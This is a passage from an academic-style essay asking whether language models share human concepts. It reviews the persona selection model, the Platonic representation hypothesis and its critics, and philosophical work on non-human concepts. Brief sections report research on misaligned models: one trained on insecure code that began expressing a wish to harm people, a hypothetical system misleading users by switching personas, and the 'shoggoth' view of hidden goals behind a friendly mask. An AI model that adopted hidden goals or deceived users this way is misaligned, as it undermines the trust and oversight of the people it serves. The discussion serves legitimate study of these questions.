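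A network would predict text better if it tracked human distinctions, but it doesn't follow that it will track them. It might get much of the improvement from cruder cues, such as "sorry" being more likely after "promised". GPT-4o failed to follow a rhyme scheme it had just defined, as one would expect from a network that has learned how definitions are worded better than it has learned to apply them. Distinctions that humans don't draw can also improve prediction. For example, a network predicts better if it can tell whether a page came from a scanned book or a web forum, and it may do so from signs that no reader has noticed.

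### Language as a store of concepts

The compression argument is stronger if language already records, in compressed form, the distinctions people have found worth making. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue that it does in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026). They describe a vocabulary as thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out and later speakers can simply learn. Their main example is number words. Very few people could invent a set of words for exact quantities, but almost anyone can learn one. People who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers all the time. Rothschild's account of language as a compressed medium is similar, but Lupyan and colleagues put more weight on the generations of speakers who did the compressing.

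They conclude that a powerful enough learner, trained to predict text, will learn "the world through human eyes". They think this includes causal links and relations between perceptions, which many researchers had thought impossible to learn from text alone.

Part of the argument comes from research on people. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with working out what others think. Some adults who lose language after a stroke find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. People also learn a new category more easily when it has a name, and learn rules less well when a task interferes with their use of language.

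Lupyan and colleagues contrast this evidence with the argument of Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), that human thought does not depend on language. Brain scans show that a network of regions responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, interpret actions or reason about other minds without words. If thinking used language, one would expect these regions to be active during those tasks too.

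Lupyan and colleagues reply that the separation in adult brains may result from practice. Skills often become specialised with expertise, so one that no longer depends on language may have needed it to develop. Reasoning about other minds seems to fit this pattern, since adults who lose their language keep the ability, while children who never had a language struggle to acquire it. This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish what the children were missing. They may have lacked words for beliefs and desires, or they may have had few conversations in which other people described their own thoughts.

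If Lupyan and colleagues are right, people get many of their concepts by learning words, and a model trained on language alone learns from the same source. It would lack what people learn through their senses, but it should learn abstractions such as number well. If Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson are right, text is a record of thinking done outside language. A model then has to infer from that record the concepts the writers already had, and it may do this by means quite unlike theirs. Writers also tend to leave out what they expect readers to know, such as that a seal is heavier than a herring.

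Even so, the training claim could be true on either view. To be useful, messages must carry the distinctions that matter to the people exchanging them, so a record of messages should preserve many of those distinctions. Piantadosi himself, in earlier work with Felix Hill, credited language models with partly humanlike concepts. The communicative view adds a reason to expect gaps in a model's concepts, and to expect that a model that sorts things and draws inferences as people do will still represent them differently inside.

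Lupyan and colleagues say that the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data. They predict that networks without language would struggle with analogies and with sophisticated reasoning about other minds. They do not report such a comparison, so their claim that language makes the difference remains a prediction.

### The persona selection model

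The compression argument is about pretraining, but AI assistants also go through post-training, which could in principle replace whatever the network took from human text. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think it mostly does not. They call their account the persona selection model and credit the main idea to earlier writers.

On this account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because so much text is by or about people. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to track what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and the network produces replies by predicting what this character would say.

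Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Reinforcing a reply raises the probability of characters who would probably have given it and lowers the probability of those who would not. This is Bayes's rule, which says that a hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is 90% likely to be conscientious and 10% likely to be malicious. A conscientious programmer would put a security flaw in a customer's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. One training example with such a flaw raises the probability of malice from 10% to about 85%. If the customer had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have supplied it, and the example would have barely changed the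 probabilities.

Experiments on further training fit this pattern. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When other researchers used the same code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the broader change did not appear. Betley and colleagues also found that a model trained to use archaic bird names could answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. The bird names and the number of states are connected only because the same kind of person would have written both, so the model appears to group texts by the kind of person who wrote them.

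Marks and colleagues also point to how assistants describe themselves. Claude has explained the human craving for sugar with phrases such as "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught this, but a network could easily have learned it from human characters in its training text. This is weak evidence about concepts, though, because a system could copy the way people talk about themselves without sorting things into the same categories.

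Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Researchers who isolate features in a pretrained network can usually find the same features after post-training. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and found a feature that had become more active. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. The harmful behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it, so the feature helped cause the behaviour. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, adds some independent support. Its probes detected emotional content in pretrained networks as well as in versions trained to follow instructions, so post-training did not create that information.

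Marks and colleagues conclude that "human concepts and human ways of thinking appear to be the native language" of AI assistants. They also caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features that arise later. If so, researchers will mostly find the humanlike ones.

Some of what assistants do does not resemble human behaviour. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limits in the network's ability to portray a sensible character. They compare the network to a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C and so has a character say it. This explanation is plausible in each case, but anyone relying on it risks counting humanlike behaviour as support and dismissing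 everything else as poor execution. It also does little to support the claim that training on human text produces human concepts, because a network that cannot portray someone who counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly lacks something that such a person has, whichever character it is portraying.

### What might lie behind the persona

Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. In one extreme view, the network has its own goals, perhaps inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant only to serve them. A popular image of this view is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and any goals belong to the characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the same research, similarly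 describes the model as "a simulator rather than a mind".

Other positions fall in between. A simple mechanism might switch between personas in a way that serves an aim none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to simulate Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user although neither character is lying. Alternatively, whatever is behind the Assistant might itself be humanlike. Another persona could be playing the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet, or the network could be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted.

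Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, which earlier tests had placed among the model's most preferred tasks. Tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message stopped just before the user gave the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then made 50 versions of the message by pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones, then swapping which task went with heads and which with tails. The model gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcomes it preferred, whereas the network before post-training typically gave each outcome about 50%.

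The missing words belonged to the user, and nothing in the message suggested that the coin was biased. A pure text predictor should therefore have favoured neither side, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired preferences, while supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text the network produces. Marks and colleagues do not think the result decides between the two views. However, models usually behave like pretrained networks when given text outside a conversation, which they count as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, with no sign that it came from a user, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file.

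These views are mainly about goals, and a system could have strange goals but ordinary concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that people might still be able to describe the goals of a system that had departed from its developers' intentions. A shoggoth that wanted more electricity would have an unwelcome goal, but electricity is a familiar concept. Conversely, a network with no goals may need distinctions that none of its characters make. It has to tell many different writers apart to predict them, and it may do so in ways that the writers would not. The persona selection model therefore better supports the claim that the Assistant character has human concepts than the claim that every concept in the network is human.

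### Convergence on a shared world

Models and people might also share concepts without the models having learned them from people. Two surveyors who map the same coast will produce similar maps even if neither has seen the other's work. Similarly, some ways of sorting things into categories may fit the world better than others, and any capable learner may end up with them.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same objects, and Huh and colleagues think that large enough networks recover something of the objects from either.

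The numbers inside one network have no fixed correspondence with the numbers inside another, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents as similar. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to an image model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared in both sets. If the picture of a seal and its caption have three neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. The average score is the alignment between the models. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with image models. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, the ones that did well on more tasks aligned better with one another.

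Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which rules out many of the complicated ways two large networks could fit the same data.

They add a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. Some learning methods place two things closer together the more often they occur together relative to chance. If seals appear in 1% of scenes and harbours in 2%, chance would put them together in 0.02% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.2%, that is ten times the chance rate. The logarithm of this ratio is called the pointwise mutual information. Suppose that every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence,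 with nothing lost. The ratios will then be the same in pictures and in text, so these methods will arrive at the same pattern of similarities from either.

Research on colour gives the argument some support. Huh and colleagues arranged colours according to how often they occur together in photographs, and got roughly the same layout as language models produce from text. Both layouts resembled the way people perceive colours.

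Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume nothing is lost. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They expect models to converge only as far as the models' data overlap. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it.

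### How much the networks agree

The highest alignment that Huh and colleagues found between a language model and an image model was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, so the agreement is real. But on average the models shared fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

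*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of alignment favour large networks. A wide network describes each item with many numbers. When there are few items, measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities then show some resemblance even between unrelated networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of getting a high score by chance.

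To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero point at the score that shuffled data exceeded only 5% of the time. If real pairs score 0.60 and this threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. It reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and linear centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. For another overall measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the shared-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the paired networks increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the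 neighbours were. The researchers call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

The neighbour measure has its own weakness, because two models can agree for lack of alternatives when the collection is small. In a collection of 1,024 varied items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models will choose it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items. An image model could then pick out a car in the same pose, while a language model picked out a caption about the same make of car. Alignment between one such pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Alignment between two image models, or between two language models, stayed stable as the collection grew. They also found that alignment with image models levelled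 off for the more recent language models. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) takes a less cautious view and calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but it doubts that the models and their capacity could fully explain it, because a representation also depends on the data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of tests on which they agree. This seems sensible, since the amount of agreement found depends so much on the test. A model trained on text about seals and a model trained on images of them would probably both separate seals from cars, but the results give much less reason to expect them to draw the same line between seals and sea lions.

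### From agreement among models to agreement with people

If the Platonic hypothesis were true in its strong form, language would not be needed for shared concepts. Koepke and colleagues note that some people have taken the hypothesis as a reason to train on text alone, because every kind of data would lead to the same result and text is the most convenient. By the same reasoning, a system that learned only from cameras, without any human sentences, would also end up with our concepts, so it would not matter that people wrote the text. Ana, who sees seals every day, and Ben, who has only read about them, would share a concept because what she sees and what he reads both derive from the same kind of animal.

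This explanation works best for concepts with obvious boundaries in the world. But the Russian words *goluboy* and *siniy* divide colors at a point where light does not change abruptly. GPT-4 drew that boundary when researchers prompted it in Russian, as one would expect if it had learned the boundary from Russian writers. Concepts such as a haiku or a mortgage exist only because of human practices. A system could perhaps learn them by watching people for long enough, but it would still be learning from people.

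The two explanations are also hard to test separately, because people made nearly all the data. They chose what to photograph, which pictures to put on Wikipedia and what to write underneath. Huh and colleagues found that image models trained on captions aligned best with language models, and that this alignment fell after further training on image classification alone. An image model and a language model may therefore agree partly because the same sort of people produced the examples for both. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that perform as people do, which could produce convergence on humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

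Convergence among models would not show that they agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that matches no human concept. The reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence make this a real possibility. They expect the greatest agreement among large systems that have to perform well on very many tasks. People have limited memories and need to do only some of those tasks, so such systems may converge on concepts that people don't have. Huh and colleagues compare their idea with the view that successful scientific theories converge on the truth. If physics has converged on the truth, it has done so partly by abandoning everyday concepts of heat and motion. As models improve, their concepts could likewise become more like human ones at first and then less like them. Direct comparisons with people are needed to find out whether this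 happens.

Showing that two systems have similar representations also does not show that they represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why with a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state whenever the animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake, but the state's causes alone do not rule out that it represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is never mistaken. If a second animal has a matching state, the same doubt applies to both.

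Landau and Keren would settle this by asking what the system uses the state for, as with the medical chatbot and the rash. If the animal responds by barking a greeting, and this goes well with dogs and badly with horses, that is a reason to say the state represents dogs. Measures of alignment don't capture how the system uses a state, because they record only how items are arranged. Experiments in which researchers change a feature and observe the effect, like the one on the harmful version of GPT-4o, are more informative about this.

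### Whether training on task success weakens the pull of human text

Training on tasks whose answers a program can check puts little pressure on a network to follow the distinctions people make in writing. Marks and colleagues mention networks that began with random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without examples of human play. The distinctions those networks learned to make in a position did not come from human writing.

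A language model, however, does not start post-training from random weights. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse what is already there, and compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Some developers go further and say that post-training mostly draws out abilities the network already had. The evidence on this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. In one study by Minder and colleagues, under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new, many of them connected with behaviour such as refusing requests. What the network does with the new features matters more than how many there are, and Marks and colleagues say they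 do not have a good way to judge this.

They expect pretraining to have less influence as developers do more post-training, especially on tasks with data that people have no experience of, such as readings from industrial sensors. Their impression was that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an informal judgement by people who work with one company's models, and it is more about how the Assistant behaves than about which distinctions the network uses to solve a problem. More post-training could in principle also make models' written reasoning drift away from ordinary language.

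On the convergence explanation, by contrast, training on a broad range of tasks should make models more alike, whether or not it makes them more like people, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Narrow training may not do even that. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose may do best with shortcuts that correspond to little in the world. A model trained heavily on a single kind of problem could learn such shortcuts in addition to the distinctions it learned from text.

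The training text is also changing. Marks and colleagues observe that pretraining data now includes writing about earlier chatbots, which seems to influence the characters that newer models simulate. As more of this text comes from other models, a later model could learn from ordinary-looking prose a distinction that an earlier model first learned through training on tasks.

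## The argument that familiar words can carry non-human concepts

A language model might use English words to express distinctions that people do not make, even if it gets most of its concepts from human text. Writers who take this possibility seriously often call AI systems alien. But "alien" has several other senses, and a system could be alien in most of them while having only ordinary human concepts.

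### What people mean by "alien"

Some people call AI alien because of where it came from or what it can do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls realising with a colleague one night in 2023 that they would live to see machines smarter than people. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026), reports his view that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, by repeating an optimisation process with a great deal of computing power until the result is too complex for even the people who trained it to describe fully. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in a post also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki adds that this intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". A system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything,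 and its capability becomes harder to judge as it surpasses them in more abilities.

A system can have an unusual origin and unusual abilities without having unusual concepts. A pocket calculator was not taught arithmetic the way a child is, and it multiplies faster than anyone, but its answer is still the product of two numbers.

A system could also have alien goals, like the shoggoth behind the friendly mask, that people could still describe. Or it could have ideas that people were unlikely to reach. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Artiles and colleagues on research proposals that make sense but that existing scientific communities would probably not come up with. Once someone writes such a proposal down, scientists can understand and test it. People can also understand new combinations of familiar concepts. Mermaids don't exist, but anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand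 what a mermaid would be.

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a stronger possibility, that a model represents and uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Only this sense of "alien" matters for whether models share our concepts. Being alien in this sense has little to do with power or danger, since a small, harmless model that was worse than people at everything could still have such a concept.

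### What "Lucie is high risk" might mean

Suppose a bank asks an AI system about a loan applicant, and the system prints "Lucie is high risk." The bank will take this to mean that Lucie may well fail to repay. Cappelen and Dever argue that the words alone do not establish that meaning, because the system could be using them to express contents of its own. The output looks like a sentence, but it might instead express something that is neither true nor false, such as a complicated constraint on a set of probabilities.

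Cappelen and Dever suggest that a system could have non-human concepts in addition to familiar ones, not that everything a chatbot writes is secretly about something else. Their later book, *Going Whole Hog* (2025), defends the view that ChatGPT has beliefs and understands language, starting from the observation that it can tell us that Paris is the capital of France. They repeat the Lucie example in a chapter they call speculative, and add that a chatbot's replies are plainly answers to our questions even if another meaning is possible, though the meaning might stop being plain in some circumstances.

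If a system trained on thousands of details about customers' spending and travel begins to label as "high risk" people who have always repaid their loans and go on doing so, the bank should start to wonder what the label means. It could conclude that the system is wrong about these customers, or that the system now uses "high risk" for something else. As with the ketch and the yawl, the choice depends on what else the system does. If it withdraws the label from Lucie when given data showing that she has repaid every loan, it is probably using the words as we do.

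Cappelen and Dever give a fuller example of a non-human concept that does not involve sentences. People in some community are dying younger than they used to, and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, economic indicators, crime reports, social media activity and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and locates it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a parasite that scientists already know, or a disease that nobody has noticed or named. But it might be a cause that does not fit categories such as disease or violence, and then people would struggle to say even what sort of thing they were looking for.

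In this example, people would at least know that the system was dividing things into those with the factor and those without it, and they might learn to recognise the factor from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also describe a map-making system that gives people no such starting point. It keeps revising its methods to represent whatever is worth representing about a place. It adopts an unfamiliar geometry, mixes spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and lets the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Nothing on the map has to refer to an object or attribute a property to it. Eventually, people might no longer recognise it as a map.

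Both examples seem coherent, which is enough to support the claim that an AI system could have non-human concepts. But neither system uses a human language. Anyone who argues that familiar words can carry such concepts still has to explain how a distinction like the data-mining system's could become the meaning of an English word.

The book also offers tentative evidence from inside a language model. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what activated individual units in GPT-2 XL, an early model, but for only a small fraction of units did the description cover much of the activity. One unit responded to expressions of certainty such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". GPT-4 tentatively linked another to truth, skin or sun. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a unit like the second might track a single distinction that people do not make. They acknowledge that it might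 instead track several familiar ones, since many units in these networks respond to more than one thing. They do not claim that the results establish non-human content.

### What could give a model's words another meaning

A model's words could differ in meaning from ours if something other than ordinary human usage determined what they meant. Cappelen and Dever think this is possible because the facts that give human words their meaning could have been different. "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of a chain of uses partly because English speakers treat names that way. If they instead went by the description each speaker had in mind, the name would refer to whoever fit that description. A machine's words might therefore get their meaning in a way that ours do not.

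Some theories of human meaning would need changing before they could apply to a machine. If speakers' intentions determine meaning and a system has no intentions, its programmers' intentions might have to be used instead. If meaning depends on what makes best sense of a speaker's perceptions and actions, the system's inputs and outputs might count as its perceptions and actions. Cappelen and Dever also mention a stranger possibility involving GPT-3, which learned from web pages archived by an organisation called Common Crawl. What GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might have depended on how Common Crawl extracted and stored the text.

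Cappelen and Dever do not accept every proposal of this kind. They imagine someone called Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing because it has quartz crystals on its upper left, and this is how rocks say things. To explain what is wrong with this claim, they compare it with claims about recessions. Creatures without money or banks could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but not by all needing haircuts, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth and haircuts are irrelevant to that.

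A proposal about meaning also has to fit the purpose that contents serve. People use names to pass on information about distant people and things, which helps explain why a name's history affects its reference. Cappelen and Dever describe an AI system that guides the global economy and constantly plays simulated games, and suggest that its outputs might express probabilities over sets of strategies for those games. This suggestion is more plausible than the claim about the rock because the proposed contents help explain how well the system does the job it was built for.

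The Common Crawl proposal does badly by this standard. The way the archive stored web pages may have influenced the network's weights, as did the order in which the training program read them, but neither explains why writing "snow is white" would be right or wrong. The ordinary English meaning explains this, because developers build chatbots to answer questions in English and people judge the answers by whether they are true in English. People made existing AI systems for purposes such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, and Cappelen and Dever themselves describe these systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien".

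Systems that talk to each other give a better reason to expect new meanings. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which Lee, Cho and Kiela took programs that had already learned to communicate in human language and trained them with rewards for succeeding at a task, not for using language well. The messages remained useful to the programs but drifted from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning. Kottur and colleagues found that programs could develop ways of communicating that achieved near-perfect results but that people could barely interpret.

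An ordinary theory of meaning can explain this kind of drift, because the programs give words a new use through practice, much as a human community does. But the new use may still express a familiar concept. If two programs come to use "Tuesday" to mean the door on the left, anyone who works out the code will understand it.

### Communicating without shared concepts

If a system did express a concept that people lacked, people could not translate its words exactly. Cappelen and Dever think people could still communicate with it, or do something close enough to communication to be useful. People might do this by finding a concept of their own that corresponds to the system's, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. Similarly, two people can attach different ideas to a name and still understand each other if the ideas are similar enough. A written description of a painting can also capture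 part of what the painting represents, though it leaves out a good deal.

Bridging is harder when the contents are neither similar nor overlapping. People can then look for something that has a similar function. "Ouch", for example, expresses pain but does not state that anyone is in pain. Someone whose language consisted entirely of statements could not translate it exactly, but they could treat it as "I am in pain" and respond sensibly to the speaker.

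People might also acquire the system's concept, a process Cappelen and Dever call integration. Suppose the system flashes a red light at certain objects and people call them "gloobish". They could define the word as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but they would still understand very little about that feature. Similarly, someone who knows no Greek could invent a word for whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means.

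People would want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. They might achieve this by deferring to the system, just as Putnam's word "beech" refers to beeches because he defers to tree experts. Cappelen and Dever have doubts, because deference may involve respecting someone's knowledge, and an AI system may not have knowledge or be a sensible thing to respect. If the system's words get their meaning from contact with other users, people could perhaps learn them by joining in. But if meaning requires conventions of trust and truthfulness, this might be impossible, because the system might be unable to take part in them.

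Safety rules show most clearly why this matters in practice. Developers who give a system a rule against injuring people assume that it has the concept of injury. If it does not, they would need to find out whether any of its own concepts is closely enough related. Cappelen and Dever suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept applies to.

A machine's concept can stop being non-human if people acquire it. Nobody had the concept of radioactivity in 1890, so a machine that had it then would have had a non-human concept, but people have that concept today. It is much harder to show that people could never acquire a concept. The data-mining case does not show this, since people might learn the new category from examples.

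### Whether different concepts could produce the same text

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) argues that speakers with entirely different concepts could produce text with the same statistics. He treats a language as a one-to-one matching between N concepts and N words, with a table of each word's probability in each context. He then imagines two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that the two share no concepts.

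Nissani reasons that since humans have N concepts, the ants could have N concepts too. He also thinks their table of probabilities could match the human one as closely as we like. The sounds and spellings of words are arbitrary, so the ants could also use our words. Both communities would then produce statistically identical text but mean something different by every word. A language model learns only the words and the table, so nothing it learned would show whether "seal" stood for the human concept or the ant one.

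Nissani concludes that language models understand nothing they write, not that they have non-human concepts. But if he is right about the ants, fluent English can never rule out non-human concepts.

Nissani's argument relies twice on the principle that what exists is possible. This works for the number of concepts, because one existing set of N concepts shows that a set can have that size. It does not work for the table, because a table that exists among people with human concepts may not be possible among speakers who have none of them. Nissani says that the probabilities result indirectly from what the concepts mean and how they are related, so one would expect very different concepts to produce different probabilities.

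Number words illustrate the difficulty. For the tables to match, the ants' word "seven" would have to appear after "three plus four is" and in the right places in every other calculation people write down. It is hard to see what else the ants could mean by it than seven.

A more limited mismatch is possible. The inhabitants of a mirror image of Earth, identical in every other detail, would write the same books as we do, though in mirror writing, and their word "left" would refer to the side we call right. No statistical analysis of the words could reveal this. Putnam's planet with a substitute for water is a similar case. But in both cases the speakers draw the same inferences as we do, so they share our concepts in the inferential sense and differ only in what some words refer to. Nissani's argument requires a much larger mismatch, in which every concept differs.

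Even if the two communities were possible, a model's words could still have a definite meaning. The text came from humans, not ants. On the account that Mandelkern and Linzen defend, this history could settle what "seal" refers to, even though the model could not work it out from the statistics. Requiring a learner to be able to work it out may also be too strict, because people might not meet that requirement. A brain receives nerve signals, and two very different worlds could in principle produce the same signals.

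Nissani replies in advance that people learn their concepts along with their words. He cites brain cells that respond to a particular person or thing whether someone sees a picture or hears a name, and says that language models have no comparable set of concepts. But research would have to establish whether a network develops anything comparable during training. A defender of the argument could say that any such representations would fit the ants' concepts equally well, since the same text produced them. If the model also learned from images, however, this reply would work only if the ants' photographs matched ours too.

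### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues define non-human concepts more formally. M is the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H is the subset of M with adequate counterparts among human concepts. The model's non-human concepts are the rest of M, the set X = M \ H, which may be empty. Human concepts that the model lacks are not in any of these sets.

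They also distinguish representations from properties. A property is any set of the network's possible internal states, however arbitrary, while a representation tracks some regularity and plays a part in the network's computation.

Their mathematical argument compares the number of properties with the number of descriptions. Every written description is a finite string of symbols, so one could list them all by length and then alphabetically. There are therefore no more descriptions than whole numbers. If the numbers in a network could vary continuously, the network would have infinitely many possible states, and no list could include every property of those states.

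An argument from the mathematician Georg Cantor shows that some properties have no finite description. Given any list of properties, we can choose a different state for each one and define a new property that state 1 has exactly when it lacks property 1, state 2 has exactly when it lacks property 2, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so it cannot be on the list. If the list contains every property that has a finite description, the new property therefore has no finite description.

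Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so an actual network has a finite number of states. With N states, there are 2^N properties, because each state can either have or lack a given property:

| Possible states | Possible properties |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 |

The last figure is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One can describe any of these properties in N binary digits by writing a 1 for each state that has it and a 0 for each state that does not. Each property needs its own description, and there are too few shorter strings for all of them, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a binary description more than ten digits shorter than N. A layer holding 4,096 numbers of 16 binary digits each has 2^65,536 possible states, so a description with one digit per state would be far too long to write out.

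These results do not show that any model has a non-human concept. A panel of nine light switches has 512 states and therefore 2^512 properties, but nobody would say it has concepts beyond our understanding. The same gap between properties and descriptions exists for a human brain. Because the argument depends only on the number of possible states, it gives no reason to think that a model's concepts differ from a person's.

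Most of the properties are also irrelevant to what the network does. Pierucci and colleagues agree that they may be arbitrary divisions, accidental correlations or noise. The fact that nearly all properties are beyond practical description is not a good reason to guess that the network uses some of them, unless training selects properties more or less at random. Almost all real numbers have no finite description, yet people manage well with the ones that do. Training selects distinctions that help a network predict text or perform tasks, and many of those are distinctions that people make.

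A property can also have a finite description without matching a human concept. If researchers found a pattern of activity in a network that nobody could interpret, they could still describe it precisely by giving its location and the numbers that define it. Pierucci and colleagues make this point themselves, since they want researchers to be able to identify a representation before knowing what it means. Such a pattern could belong to X despite having a finite description, so we cannot determine what is in X by counting the properties that lack one.

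Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that networks can approximate a very wide range of mathematical functions, whether or not those functions correspond to anything people understand. This is good reason to think that a network's design does not confine it to human concepts, but what the network learns depends on its training. Pierucci and colleagues therefore leave it to experiments to establish whether trained models have any non-human concepts.

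### What would count as evidence

Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature in a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that seems about to resolve but does not, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a step late in a program that changes its result. People might call all of these broken expectations, but the model might be using a more precise distinction that includes these cases and leaves out many other broken expectations.

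They also ask what might lie halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents each as a list of numbers, one can always average the lists. The average would matter only if the model used it, for example if moving the model's activity towards the average changed its writing in a consistent way that no existing concept described.

Another of their examples is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share some detail of spelling. It is an odd example of something for which people have no adequate concept, because they could describe it completely once they had discovered it. Whether their concept of it counts as adequate depends on what "adequate" means. If people must already have a word for a distinction, non-human concepts will be common but not very interesting, whereas if any description is enough, there may be none. A more useful test is whether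 people could learn to apply the distinction to new cases and reason with it, without checking each case against the model.

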